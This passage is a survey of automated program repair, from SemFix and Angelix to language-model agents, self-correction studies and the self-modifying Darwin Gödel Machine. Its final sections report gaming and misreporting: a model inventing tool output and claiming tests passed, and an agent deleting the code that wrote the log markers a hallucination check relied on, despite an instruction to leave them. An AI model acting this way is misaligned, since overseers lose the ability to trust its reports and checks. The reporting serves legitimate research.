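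When the unknown is a number, the tool needs a further step to find out what each test requires. Nguyen and colleagues use a function from an aircraft collision-avoidance program, in which the line `bias = down_sep` should be `bias = up_sep + 100`. The function later returns 1 if bias is greater than down_sep, and 0 otherwise. SemFix runs each test normally up to the faulty line, puts a symbol X in place of the value of bias, and follows both branches from there, noting the condition for each. This is symbolic execution. In a test where down_sep is 110, one branch requires X > 110 and returns 1, and the other requires X ≤ 110 and returns 0. The expected output is 1, so X must be greater than 110. Three of the tests reach the line:

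| inhibit | up_sep | down_sep | Expected output | Constraint on the new expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | at most 100 |
| 1 | 11 | 110 | 1 | more than 110 |
| 1 | −20 | 60 | 1 | more than 60 |

SemFix tries simple expressions first, starting with a constant, but no constant can be both at most 100 and more than 110. Next it allows one addition. For up_sep + *c*, the first test requires *c* to be at most 100 and the second requires it to be at least 100, so *c* must be 100, which also satisfies the third test. No other sum of two variables, or of a variable and a constant, meets all three constraints, so in this case the tests determine the answer completely.

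SemFix uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, instead of trying all these sums one by one. It gives the solver a set of components, such as variables, a constant and a plus sign. Numbers in the formula represent the position of each component and which output feeds which input, so any solution can be read back as an expression. To keep the formula small, SemFix starts with only the failing tests and adds another test when a candidate patch fails it.

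Nguyen and colleagues compared SemFix with GenProg on 90 faulty versions of five small programs, with 50 tests per program and a four-minute limit. SemFix repaired 48 versions and GenProg repaired 16. Of the 14 versions with a wrong arithmetic expression, SemFix repaired six and GenProg repaired none. With only ten tests per program, the totals were higher, at 56 and 35, presumably because some patches that passed the ten tests would have failed others.

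Most of that advantage may depend on the kind of bug. Researchers had planted the faults in those 90 versions, and many needed only a changed expression. On nine real bugs in GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands, each tool repaired four. One of SemFix's four was in the copy command, which failed to delete a file when it should have. The patch made a later check report that the file was already gone. The test then produced the expected output, which satisfied the constraint.

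SemFix can change only one line. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, in *Angelix*, removed that limit, which matters for bugs like this one, also from Coreutils and simplified here:

```c
if (end < start)
    end = start;
field = xzalloc(end / 8 + 1);
```

The program crashes at the last line, which reserves memory. The developers made that line run only when `end` is not zero. They also removed the first two lines, because the assignment there would have made `end` non-zero just before the check.

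Angelix puts a condition that is always true in front of the last line, and then replaces both conditions and the assigned value with unknowns. For each test it looks for angelic values, which are values that would make the test pass if the unknowns took them. With two tests, it found four combinations:

| Test | Path | First condition | Assigned value | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | false | not reached | false |
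| 1 | B | true | 0 | false |
| 2 | C | false | not reached | true |
| 2 | D | true | 3 | true |

Mechtaev and colleagues call the set of combinations for a test its angelic forest. Angelix also records the values of the program's variables at each point. The solver then searches for expressions that make the program follow one of the listed paths in every test while changing the old code as little as possible. Here the solution uses paths A and C. The first condition became `0`, which is always false, and the second became `!(end == 0)`, so the patch does the same as the developers' fix.

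A list of values doesn't grow with the size of the program, so Angelix can handle much larger programs than earlier tools of its kind. But the list leaves out some values that would work, and Angelix may miss a repair that needs one of them. On 82 faulty versions of five programs, the largest with 2.8 million lines, it repaired 28, taking 32 minutes on average. Ten of the patches were equivalent to the developers' own. The search tool SPR repaired 31, with 11 equivalent, and GenProg repaired 11, with one equivalent. The researchers specified which files contained the bugs, as earlier experimenters had done for the other tools. Six of Angelix's patches worked by deleting functionality, compared with 13 of SPR's, and an earlier audit had found that most of GenProg's did the same.

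Angelix also repaired Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that let attackers read memory they weren't authorized to see. The developers' fix discards a request if 1 + 2 + payload + 16 is greater than the length of the received record. Angelix's patch answers a request only if payload + 18 is less than that length. The two checks are equivalent because the values are whole numbers.

A tool of this kind can output the constraint along with the patch. For the delivery function, a maintainer could see that the condition has to be false for a 15-pound order, and confirm it by following the code, since a true condition would set the fee to 0. This is a reason to remove `x > 10`, but if the solver returned `x > 15`, the constraint would give no reason for preferring 15 to 20. *SemFix and Beyond* (Roychoudhury, 2016) describes such methods as extracting formal specifications from tests, and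 a specification extracted this way can contain no more about what the shop wanted than the tests did.

### Choosing among patches that pass

The fifteen conditions from `x > 15` to `x > 29` give the same answers on all four delivery tests. Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) describe tools that save time by running a test only once for expressions that take the same values throughout it. But the tool still has to pick one of the fifteen conditions, and the tests give no basis for choosing.

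Many tools, including Angelix, prefer the smallest change. This would favour `x > 15` over `x == 30`, which changes the comparison as well as the number, but a small patch can still pass the tests and be slightly wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a function that should look for a character in a string of *k* characters, but whose loop `i < k-1` stops before the last one. A bad patch could pass the three tests by returning true whenever the character is a question mark or an exclamation mark, because those are the characters in the tests. They write that the smallest fix is to change the loop condition to `i <= k`. That is much better, but it makes the loop read one position beyond the last character. The correct condition is `i < k`.

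Prophet uses a different source of information, the patches that people have written for other bugs. Long and Rinard (2015), in *Prophet*, give every candidate a probability that combines two parts. One comes from fault localisation and depends on where the change is. The other depends on what the change is like, and has the form

exp(*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …)

where each *f* is a feature of the change and each *w* is a weight. Training sets the weights so that the patches people actually wrote become as probable as possible. To take invented numbers, suppose that a condition testing a variable used in the next line has a weight of 1.2, and a condition that is always false has a weight of −0.7. If two candidates change the same place and have one of these features each, Prophet considers the first exp(1.9), or about 6.7, times as likely as the second.

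Prophet tests the candidates in order of probability, so a better ranking makes a correct patch more likely to come before a merely plausible one. The candidates come from SPR, which ranks them by handwritten rules. A July 2015 version of *Prophet* reports correct patches for 15 of 69 real bugs, compared with 11 for the best previous system, which relied on handwritten rules. The gain is modest, but it suggests that correct patches have something in common across projects. Long and Rinard call the model application-independent in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*.

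The record here is a score, which a developer could break down to see which features raised a candidate above its rivals and by how much. But the weights summarise what programmers usually do, so they would be the same whether or not the shop wanted free delivery above 20 pounds.

Another option is to let the developer choose. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) presents iFix, a tool that sorts the plausible patches into at most five groups of similar ones and picks one from each. The developer compares how these behave when the program runs, gives feedback, and gets a narrower selection. For the delivery function, a person who knows the shop's rule could recognise the right condition from the delivery charge each candidate produces for orders of 20 and 21 pounds.

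### Templates and industrial use

Some programming mistakes are common and almost always have the same fix. PAR, the tool with the template for a missing value, relied on this. Gao and colleagues list ten of its templates, including one that checks whether an array index is within bounds and one that replaces an argument of a function call with another of a compatible type. They report that PAR produced more acceptable patches than genetic programming did. In *Mining Fix Patterns for FindBugs Violations* (2017), a fix pattern consists of a code context in which it applies and a set of change operations.

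Writing templates by hand is slow, so later tools extract them from past fixes. In an example from Gao and colleagues, one edit changed `handler.Handle(request)` to `handler.Handle(request, token)`, and another changed `TestSubject.Handle(request)` to `TestSubject.Handle(request, token)`. The name before the dot differs, so the tool replaces it with a placeholder that matches any name. It keeps `Handle` and `request`, which both edits share, and produces a rule that adds `token` to any such call. The rule doesn't include the reason the call needs a token, because neither edit contains it.

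Many of the fixes that such tools learn from address warnings from static analysers, programs that look for likely mistakes in code without running it. *AVATAR* (2018) took patterns from these fixes and applied them to bugs that failing tests had revealed.

Facebook has used the approach on its own code. As *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes, the company's tool Getafix learns from pairs of files, one from before a fix and one from after. It turns each file into a tree that represents the code's structure, matches the corresponding parts of the two trees, and extracts the edits. It then groups similar edits into a hierarchy of patterns, from narrow ones that fit a few cases closely to broad ones that fit many. The grouping also helps when a programmer made unrelated changes in the same commit. To repair new code, Getafix finds places that match the "before"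 side of a pattern, rewrites them to match the "after" side, and ranks the results by how likely they are to be correct. During code review, engineers get a suggested fix along with certain analyser warnings, such as those about a null pointer (a reference to an object that isn't there).

SapFix, which Facebook announced in 2018, tries to repair crashes found by Sapienz, a testing tool that operates the company's phone apps automatically until something breaks. SapFix can undo the recent change that caused the crash, apply a repair template, or try small mutations of the code. Some of the templates come from Getafix. SapFix tests the candidate patches and sends one that passes to an engineer, who decides whether to accept it.

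Both tools are much narrower in scope than GenProg or Angelix, which try to repair any bug that a test can reveal. They target common faults with short fixes, and an engineer decides whether to accept each patch. The lack of an explanation is therefore less of a problem, because the warning or crash report already identifies the fault and the engineer can read the whole patch quickly. But a template that adds a null check stops the crash without showing why the object was missing, and the engineer who approves the patch may never learn the cause.

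## Repair by language models and coding agents

A language model generates a patch the way it generates any other text, rather than choosing from a list of fixes as a template tool does. Its input can include the code, the tests, and what people have said about the bug in ordinary language.

### One token at a time

Language models work with tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a number or a bracket. The model uses all the text so far, known as the context, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation with the longer text, so a patch of 50 tokens takes 50 rounds.

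The delivery function from the previous section gives free delivery on orders over 10 pounds instead of 20. Suppose the context contains that function and a complaint from the shop: "Delivery should be free on orders over 20 pounds, but we just sent out a 15-pound order without charging." The model has started on the corrected line and has reached `if (x`. To take invented numbers, it might give `>` a probability of 0.85 and `>=` a probability of 0.12, and after either of them it might give `20` a probability of 0.95. The probability of a longer piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it:

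- `x > 20`: 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81
- `x >= 20`: 0.12 × 0.95 ≈ 0.11

If the software draws ten patches, it should get `x > 20` about eight times and `x >= 20`, which is wrong only for an order of exactly 20 pounds, about once. SemFix could not have distinguished `x > 20` from `x > 15`, because it had only the four tests.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls this a much simpler and "less interpretable process" than designing software for each ability separately. OpenAI tracks progress by log-perplexity, the average of −log *p* over text kept out of training, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models.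 If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the actual next token rose from 37% to over 45%. The measure isn't specific to bugs, and OpenAI says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values.

Developers often train a language model further to repair code. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes training on pairs of faulty and fixed code, and training that rewards the model when its code runs correctly or is secure. So a piece of code may be a likely output because programmers often write it, or because similar code earned a reward during training.

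A language model can write any sequence of tokens, including text that isn't a program. GenProg and SemFix instead search a defined space of edits. GenProg can insert only statements that already occur in the program, and SemFix can combine only the components it has, so we can say exactly which patches they can't produce.

In *Standard GI Mutations vs. LLM Edits in Random Sampling and Local Search*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues tried to make Java code faster using random samples of two sorts of edit: edits of fixed kinds, and edits that a language model wrote in response to prompts. The fixed kinds more often produced valid Java. But 292 of the model's patches passed all the unit tests with a medium-length prompt and 230 with a detailed one, compared with 166 and 91 for the two fixed kinds of edit. With the shortest prompt, none of the model's patches passed, often because the output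 was not valid code. The model also repeated itself, and the fixed edits produced over 50% more distinct patches. The tests mostly show that an edit broke nothing, so the experiment doesn't measure repair directly. It does suggest that a model proposes usable code more often than random editing does, but with less variety.

### A script or a loop

GenProg and SemFix need a failing test, but many newer tools start from an issue, which is a user's description of a problem in ordinary language. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, point out that a test for the bug may not exist in that case. They divide the work into locating the code to change, writing candidate patches, validating them and selecting one. Some tools prepare the project first, for instance by mapping which functions call which.

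The designs differ in whether people or the model decides the next step. Yang and colleagues list Agentless (2024) among the tools whose steps people have scripted, and SWE-agent (2024) among those in which the model decides. The shop's complaint can serve as a sample issue for both. Suppose the shop's software has many files. The faulty function is in `delivery.c`, and the same wrong number in `basket.c` makes the website announce free delivery as soon as a basket exceeds 10 pounds. The details of the two runs below are invented, but the steps follow the designs.

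Agentless works through a fixed pipeline:

1. **Locate.** A script gives the model the issue and a list of the project's files, and asks which ones probably need changing. The model names `delivery.c`. The script then shows it an outline of that file, and after that the code of the functions it picks, until it has narrowed the choice to a few lines.
2. **Propose.** The script asks for a patch to those lines ten times. Eight answers change the condition to `x > 20`, one changes it to `x >= 20`, and one leaves the condition alone and sets the fee to 5 on line 3.
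3. **Validate.** The script runs the project's existing tests, which cover orders of 3, 8 and 30 pounds. The patch to line 3 now charges for the 30-pound order, so the script discards it. The model also writes a test for the complaint, in which a 15-pound order should cost 5 pounds to deliver. The other nine patches pass it.
4. **Select.** The script groups identical patches and submits the one that occurs most often, `x > 20`.

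The vote in step 4 counts how often the model gave each answer, so it favours the answer the model was most likely to give. That works well here, but if the model had misread the complaint in most of its answers, the misreading would have won the vote.

SWE-agent instead gives the model the issue and a set of commands for searching, opening and editing files and for running programs. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the context, and the model continues from there. This goes on until the model writes the command to submit. A run might look like this:

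| Command | Output |
|---|---|
| Search the project for "delivery" | Matches in `delivery.c` and two other files |
| Open `delivery.c` | The function, with `x > 10` on line 2 |
| Run the function on an order of 15 pounds | 0 |
| Change `x > 10` to `x > 20` | The edited function |
| Run it on 15 pounds again | 5 |
| Search the project for `> 10` | A match in `basket.c` |
| Change that number to 20 as well | The edited file |
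| Run all the tests | All pass |
| Submit | The two edits |

The model produces each command token by token, as it does the code in the patch. It searched for `> 10` because that command was a likely continuation of the text at that point, and no rule required it. In another run on the same issue, the model might submit after the second check on 15 pounds and leave the wrong message on the website. Agentless could have found `basket.c` only in step 1, because none of its later steps looks for more files.

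Yang and colleagues conclude that pipelines offer reproducible control at moderate cost. Agents can handle bugs that span several places or files, but they are slower and more complex. A pipeline's control covers only the order of the steps, so the model can still give a different answer each time it is called. The main difference for someone judging the result is that they can learn from a pipeline's script in advance what the model will see and when, whereas with an agent they have to read the record of the particular run.

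The harness can matter as much as the model. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports on a Northwestern University experiment with 112 real security bugs. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. A hidden background check in one tool, Claude Code, made commands stall, which looked like poor performance by the model.

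### Other designs

Yang and colleagues reviewed 63 repair systems published between January 2022 and June 2025, of which 21 rely on further training. This can require little training, as with RepairLLaMA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition, 0.06% of the model's size, on 4,000 pairs of faulty and fixed code. KNOD builds the programming language's grammar into training and restricts the choice of tokens to those the grammar allows. This makes its patches much more likely to compile, but helps less with a mistake like `x > 10`, which is grammatically valid.

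Fourteen systems prompt a model once and use what it writes. Another 14 are pipelines, some of which run the tests and return any failures to the model for another attempt. In either design, developers can add material to the prompt, such as similar past bugs with their fixes, or variable values from a failing run.

The remaining 14 leave the next step to the model. Seven appeared in 2024 and seven in the first half of 2025, with none from 2022 or 2023. Some use a model to judge patches without running them. Jiang and colleagues also report a shift from writing better prompts for general models towards using trial and reward to train models specifically to work as agents.

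### Systems in use in 2026

The systems that companies describe in 2026 tend to combine the two designs. People define the stages in advance, and an agent decides what to do within each stage. These systems also tend to require a person to approve a patch before it is applied to the running software.

Google's CodeMender scans a project for likely security flaws, then tries to confirm each one by building an attack and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer controls, according to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches*. Google says this reduces false alarms. The agent writes a patch for each confirmed flaw, and a model acting as judge checks whether the patch might break something else. The developer receives a diff, a list of the lines removed and added, and nothing enters the project until a person approves it.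 Google calls CodeMender a step towards a "self-healing" development process.

An attack that succeeds in the sandbox shows that the flaw is real, and anyone can run it again. The judge's verdict, like the patch, is text generated by a language model, so it is closer to a second opinion than to a test, though it may well catch mistakes.

OpenAI uses agents to keep ChatGPT fast, in a system it calls the Performance Factory. When a monitor detects a slowdown, an agent investigates, records its findings and proposes a fix, which an engineer reviews. After the fix goes live, another agent checks whether speed has returned to normal. This is much like IBM's control loop, except that the response can be a change to the code. OpenAI gives the investigating agent tools and instructions, which its engineers wrote based on how they investigate slowdowns themselves. The instructions are to find out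 when the slowdown began, identify the affected requests, and check whether a new release or a changed setting could explain it. OpenAI says that in just over three months the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600, which leaves well over half without an identified cause.

### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran a pipeline of agents on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. The agents looked for flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. OpenAI says in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, that the run validated 948 such flaws and generated patches for them. The agents used a new model for security work, which ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies as GPT-6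 Cyber.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* lists five stages, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* supplies most of the numbers:

| Stage | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Agents pick out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code, and others look for flaws there | 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours |
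| Validation | Agents try to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Exploitability assessment | Agents try to build working attacks from the most promising flaws | 1,169 attacks that gave full control, from 948 distinct flaws |
| Patch generation | The model writes patches | Patches for the 948 flaws |
| Human review | Researchers check every attack, patch and severity rating | Hundreds of reports and patches sent to the kernel's maintainers so far |

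The run cost $1,213,430 in model usage charges, or about $1,280 per flaw. This covers finding, attacking and patching the flaws, but not the reviewers' time.

For each patch, OpenAI gave the model the relevant source code and instructions on good practice. According to TechRadar, the instructions included checking the patch without running it, following the conventions of nearby code, and looking for variants of the flaw. The French technology site Clubic reports that several of the first patches risked slowing down the kernel or missed other variants of the flaw. A test that repeats the original attack would not detect either problem. OpenAI made several adjustments before sending patches out.

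The reviewers also found that, of 200 successes the agents reported in an early run, 20 had gained control through a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then tightened the rules of the task and added an independent check that each attack uses the intended flaw. A check for full control alone would have passed all 20. This matters for repair because a working attack is a natural test for a patch. If the attack uses some other flaw, a correct patch will seem to have failed, and a patch that stops the attack may leave the assigned flaw in place.

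It is not known how many of the patches the maintainers have accepted, and Clubic notes that OpenAI doesn't give a number. By the end of the run and the manual analysis, ten days in all, maintainers had already patched 61 of the flaws, another 43 had patches waiting in the kernel's staging process, and 299 were being publicly reported or discussed. These figures don't show how many of the patches were accepted, because the press reports don't say who wrote the patches they count. TechRadar takes the numbers as a sign that some of the flaws were not new.

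Maintainers have limited time, which is one reason to send a patch with each report. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security company Tuskira of 1,596 flaws that Anthropic found with its model Claude Mythos Preview and reported to open-source projects. Anthropic reported about 25 flaws a day, while the projects visibly fixed about 1.5 a day. Only about 6% had a patch when Tuskira counted, though some projects fix flaws without announcing it. OpenAI argues that automatic patch writing has become "essential" for keeping up.

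But someone also has to review each patch, and a bad one adds to the work. Clubic reports that in October Google suspended part of its reward programme for finding flaws in open-source software because invalid automated reports had swamped it. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true".

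### What people can inspect

An agent leaves a more readable record than a genetic search does. Its trajectory records, in order, the messages, the files it opened, the edits it made, and the commands it ran with their results. The diff shows exactly what changed. A reviewer can rerun the commands and check that the outputs match.

In the Northwestern experiment, the recorded steps showed where three agents' patches had come from. One agent with access to web search fetched the project's own fix within its first four steps, and later reported that its patch followed the same approach. Another searched the project's history, found an earlier fix for a related bug and reproduced it almost line for line. A third read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch, and its edits matched that patch exactly. From the diffs alone, all three patches would have looked like good repairs. Their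 source matters when judging how an agent would do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Most edits have no such obvious source. In the run on the delivery function, the trajectory contains the complaint about 20 pounds, followed by the model's edit, `x > 20`. A reviewer would probably be right to infer that the complaint led to the edit, but the trajectory doesn't record that connection. People who use a model over the internet usually don't have its weights. Someone who does could repeat the calculation and confirm that `20` had a probability of 0.95 at that point. That probability comes from billions of multiplications and additions, none of which carries a label such as "the shop's rule". Researchers can interpret some fragments of these calculations, but not yet enough to tell why one edit was more likely than another.

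Prophet's scores and GenProg's random draws were easier to explain. There is more to find out about a language model's edit, because the context and the weights completely determine the probability of each token before the software picks one. The model may write an explanation alongside its patch, but it produces that text by the same process, and the explanation may not match the calculation behind the edit.

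The same applies to what an agent leaves undone. If the agent had submitted after fixing `delivery.c`, the trajectory would show that it never searched for other uses of the wrong number, but not why it stopped. A reviewer who read only the diff's one correct line would have no reason to think of `basket.c`, and would have to search the project to find the mistake there.

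## Systems that correct their own output or their own code

When a coding agent runs its patch and a test fails, the model gets information that was not already in its context. If the model only rereads the patch, any correction has to come from the same weights that produced the mistake. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) calls feedback that a model generates itself intrinsic, and feedback from tools, tests or other outside sources extrinsic.

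Suppose a model has repaired the shop's delivery function with `x >= 20`, which wrongly gives free delivery on an order of exactly 20 pounds. If asked to check its work, the model may notice the words "over 20 pounds" in the complaint, or it may misread them again. A test that expects a delivery fee of 5 on that order will fail because the function returns 0, however the model reads the complaint.

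### The first results

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) summarises three papers from 2023 that shaped the debate. In one, Chen and colleagues introduced Self-Debug, which gives a model the results of running its own code, and showed that models could then find and fix some of their bugs. In another, Huang and colleagues (not the group behind AM-Bench) found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. According to *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), the models' accuracy could even fall, meaning that they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

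Repairing a program uses tokens that could have gone into a completely new attempt, so Olausson and colleagues compared repair with sampling another program using the same number of tokens. They concluded that self-repair is "not a silver bullet". GPT-4 benefited substantially from it, but the weaker GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

### Newer models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and in it they often go back over an answer they have already reached. *First Try Matters* (2025) sorted such reflections on mathematics problems by whether they changed the answer, and over 90% did not. Some of these confirmed a correct answer and only added time, but others repeated a wrong one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

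A model may be able to correct an error but fail to do so in its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this blind spot, which is roughly the share of errors that a model can correct when they come from someone else but misses when they are its own. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that appending the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. So a model's failure to object to its own patch is weak evidence that the patch is right.

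Results for code are much better with outside feedback. Arimbur gave seven models short Python problems from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP. When a program failed its tests, the model received the problem, its previous program and the error message, and had up to four more attempts. Every model improved, with most of the gain coming in the first two rounds. On HumanEval, the share of problems solved rose from 67.1% to 76.8% for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and from 86.6% to 96.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

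But the tests that produced the error messages also decided whether a problem counted as solved, so these rates count plausible programs. An error message can contain the failing test's input and expected output, so a model could pass by handling that input as a special case. Some of the gain also didn't come from debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most on HumanEval, by 17.1 percentage points, partly because its reasoning text had sometimes prevented the test software from extracting its first program.

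Models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name identifies the mistake almost completely, but when the program gives a wrong answer, the model has to work out which part of the logic is at fault.

### Whether the feedback does the work

Arimbur found that repairing a failed program compares better with resampling, or starting again, as models get more capable. For small models, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that starting again worked better. The experiment tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and allowed eight attempts per problem. The model either tried again without seeing its failed program, saw the program with real feedback from running it, or, in a placebo condition, saw the program without the feedback.

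Real feedback did not measurably outperform the placebo for any model size. Seeing the failed program lowered the pass rate by 6.1 percentage points for the smallest model and 6.9 points for the middle one, compared with starting over. For the largest model, the best repair method raised the pass rate by 0.8 points, which could be chance, and used two and a half times as many output tokens.

These small models needed another attempt, and the error message made no measurable difference. Someone reading the trajectory of a successful repair will naturally conclude that the message led to the fix, because a working program follows it. Larger models probably do use error messages, given Arimbur's results, but he had no placebo condition to confirm it.

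### Revising code against a generated test

Issues seldom come with a test, so many tools have a model write one and then revise the code until the code passes. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how far passing a model-written test can be trusted. They used TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 issues from open-source Python projects. It derives from SWE-bench, a benchmark that takes both the issues and the developers' own tests from changes that resolved the issues (*TDD-Bench Verified*, 2024). The experimenters use the developers' tests only for scoring, and the repair tool never sees them.

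First, Agentless, the pipeline from the previous section, wrote a patch for each issue, and another tool used the same model to write a test from the issue and the old code. If the patch failed the test, a model acting as critic read the logs and chose whether to revise the code or the test. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds and stopped when the test failed on the old code and passed on the new. Until then, it kept a revised pair of code and test only if it scored higher than the previous pair. A third of the score depended on the test failing on the old code, a third on its passing on the new code, and a third on how many of the changed lines the test ran.

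| Model | Patches | Pass the generated test | Of these, fail the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patches | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| | Added by revision | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| | Total | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First patches | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| | Added by revision | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |
| | Total | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Both counts grow because the loop revises only patches that fail the generated test, so the 50 wrong patches among Claude's 229 initial passes remain. The loop revises the other 220 patches and gets 22 of them to pass, but 14 of those are wrong.

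One of the wrong patches was for Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages displayed stored data as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, but the correct format, JSON, requires double quotes. The generated test checked only this example. The revised patch converts the data to JSON and shows an "empty" placeholder if the conversion fails, so an administrator would see the placeholder where there was data. The developers' test also includes a value that can't be converted, and requires the page to show it unchanged.

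The 22 revised patches come from issues where the first attempt had already failed a test. These issues may be harder than the rest, so the experiment doesn't show that revision makes patches worse. Revision helped Claude slightly. Eight of the 22 patches were correct, but one of those issues already had a correct patch, and revision broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five. The larger difference was in how reliably passing the generated test indicated a correct patch. Of Claude's patches that passed on the first attempt, 78% were correct, compared with 36% of those that passed only after revision.

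Hiding the test from the model didn't solve the problem. When Claude saw only whether a patch passed or failed, 13 of its 18 newly passing patches still failed the withheld tests. When Ahmed and colleagues also removed the extra material about the failure, 8 of 14 failed. These numbers are too small to rank the variants, but a pass after revision was not reliable in any of them. Better tests helped only a little. When the loop used the developers' own tests, Claude resolved 243 issues, up from 229.

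When code and test disagreed, the model usually changed the code. Claude did so in 18 of its 22 cases and changed only the test in three. Changing the code is sensible if the test is right, but the test may be based on the same misreading of the issue as the patch. Wu and colleagues point out that withholding the test until the tool has chosen its patch would not remove that problem.

Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may write better tests. But the tests would have to be much better before passing them after 15 rounds of revision meant as much as passing them on the first attempt.

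### Agents that rewrite their own program

A coding agent is itself a program, so it can edit its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would do this only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and use tests instead. Their system leaves the language model as it is and changes the Python program around it, including the prompts, the tools and the order of work. Each round has five steps:

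1. **Select.** The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. **Diagnose.** A model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it attempted, and proposes one improvement that should help with any project.
3. **Change.** The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
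4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 tasks from a benchmark. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. **Archive.** The system keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent could run commands and edit files, but its editing tool could only overwrite a whole file. A descendant, number 24 in the archive, got a command that replaces one exact piece of text and fails if that text occurs more than once. Many later improvements built on this agent. Later versions also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

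After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions of the system that always used the first agent to make the changes, or that kept only the latest agent, did worse. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

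The 50% was measured on tasks that also guided the selection. The prompt for the diagnosis step included the withheld tests for the task being diagnosed, though the agent never saw these while attempting a task. Some of the gain could therefore be overfitting. Better evidence comes from tests with a benchmark or model that the run did not use. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

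### The missing markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to make its agents more honest. When the context got very long, the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its output without running anything. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and described what each had verified, but no tests had run.

To detect made-up tool calls, the researchers had the agent's program put special markers in the log whenever it used a tool. A model that made up a call tended to imitate the markers too, so markers in its ordinary text revealed the made-up call. An agent could score up to 2 points, for avoiding made-up calls and then for using real tools throughout. The researchers hid the function that looked for the markers from the agents, because the agents got around the check more often when they could read it.

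One agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by legitimate means, such as removing made-up tool output from the text. Another scored the full 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model continued to make up tool calls, but the check found nothing because the model no longer had markers to imitate.

The edit replaces the markers with a tidier record of each tool call, and a comment explains that the program now uses a structured format. It doesn't look like sabotage, and a reviewer who didn't know about the check might well have approved it. Because the edit raised the score, selection would have favoured it however the model arrived at it. The diff can't show whether the model's calculation had anything to do with defeating the check, or whether the higher score was a side effect of a routine clean-up.

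The researchers had blocked the agents' access to the checking function, but the function relied on log entries written by code that the agents could change. The check was therefore only as reliable as that code. The researchers found the problem by comparing the agent's perfect score with what the agent actually did.

### Editing the procedure for improvement

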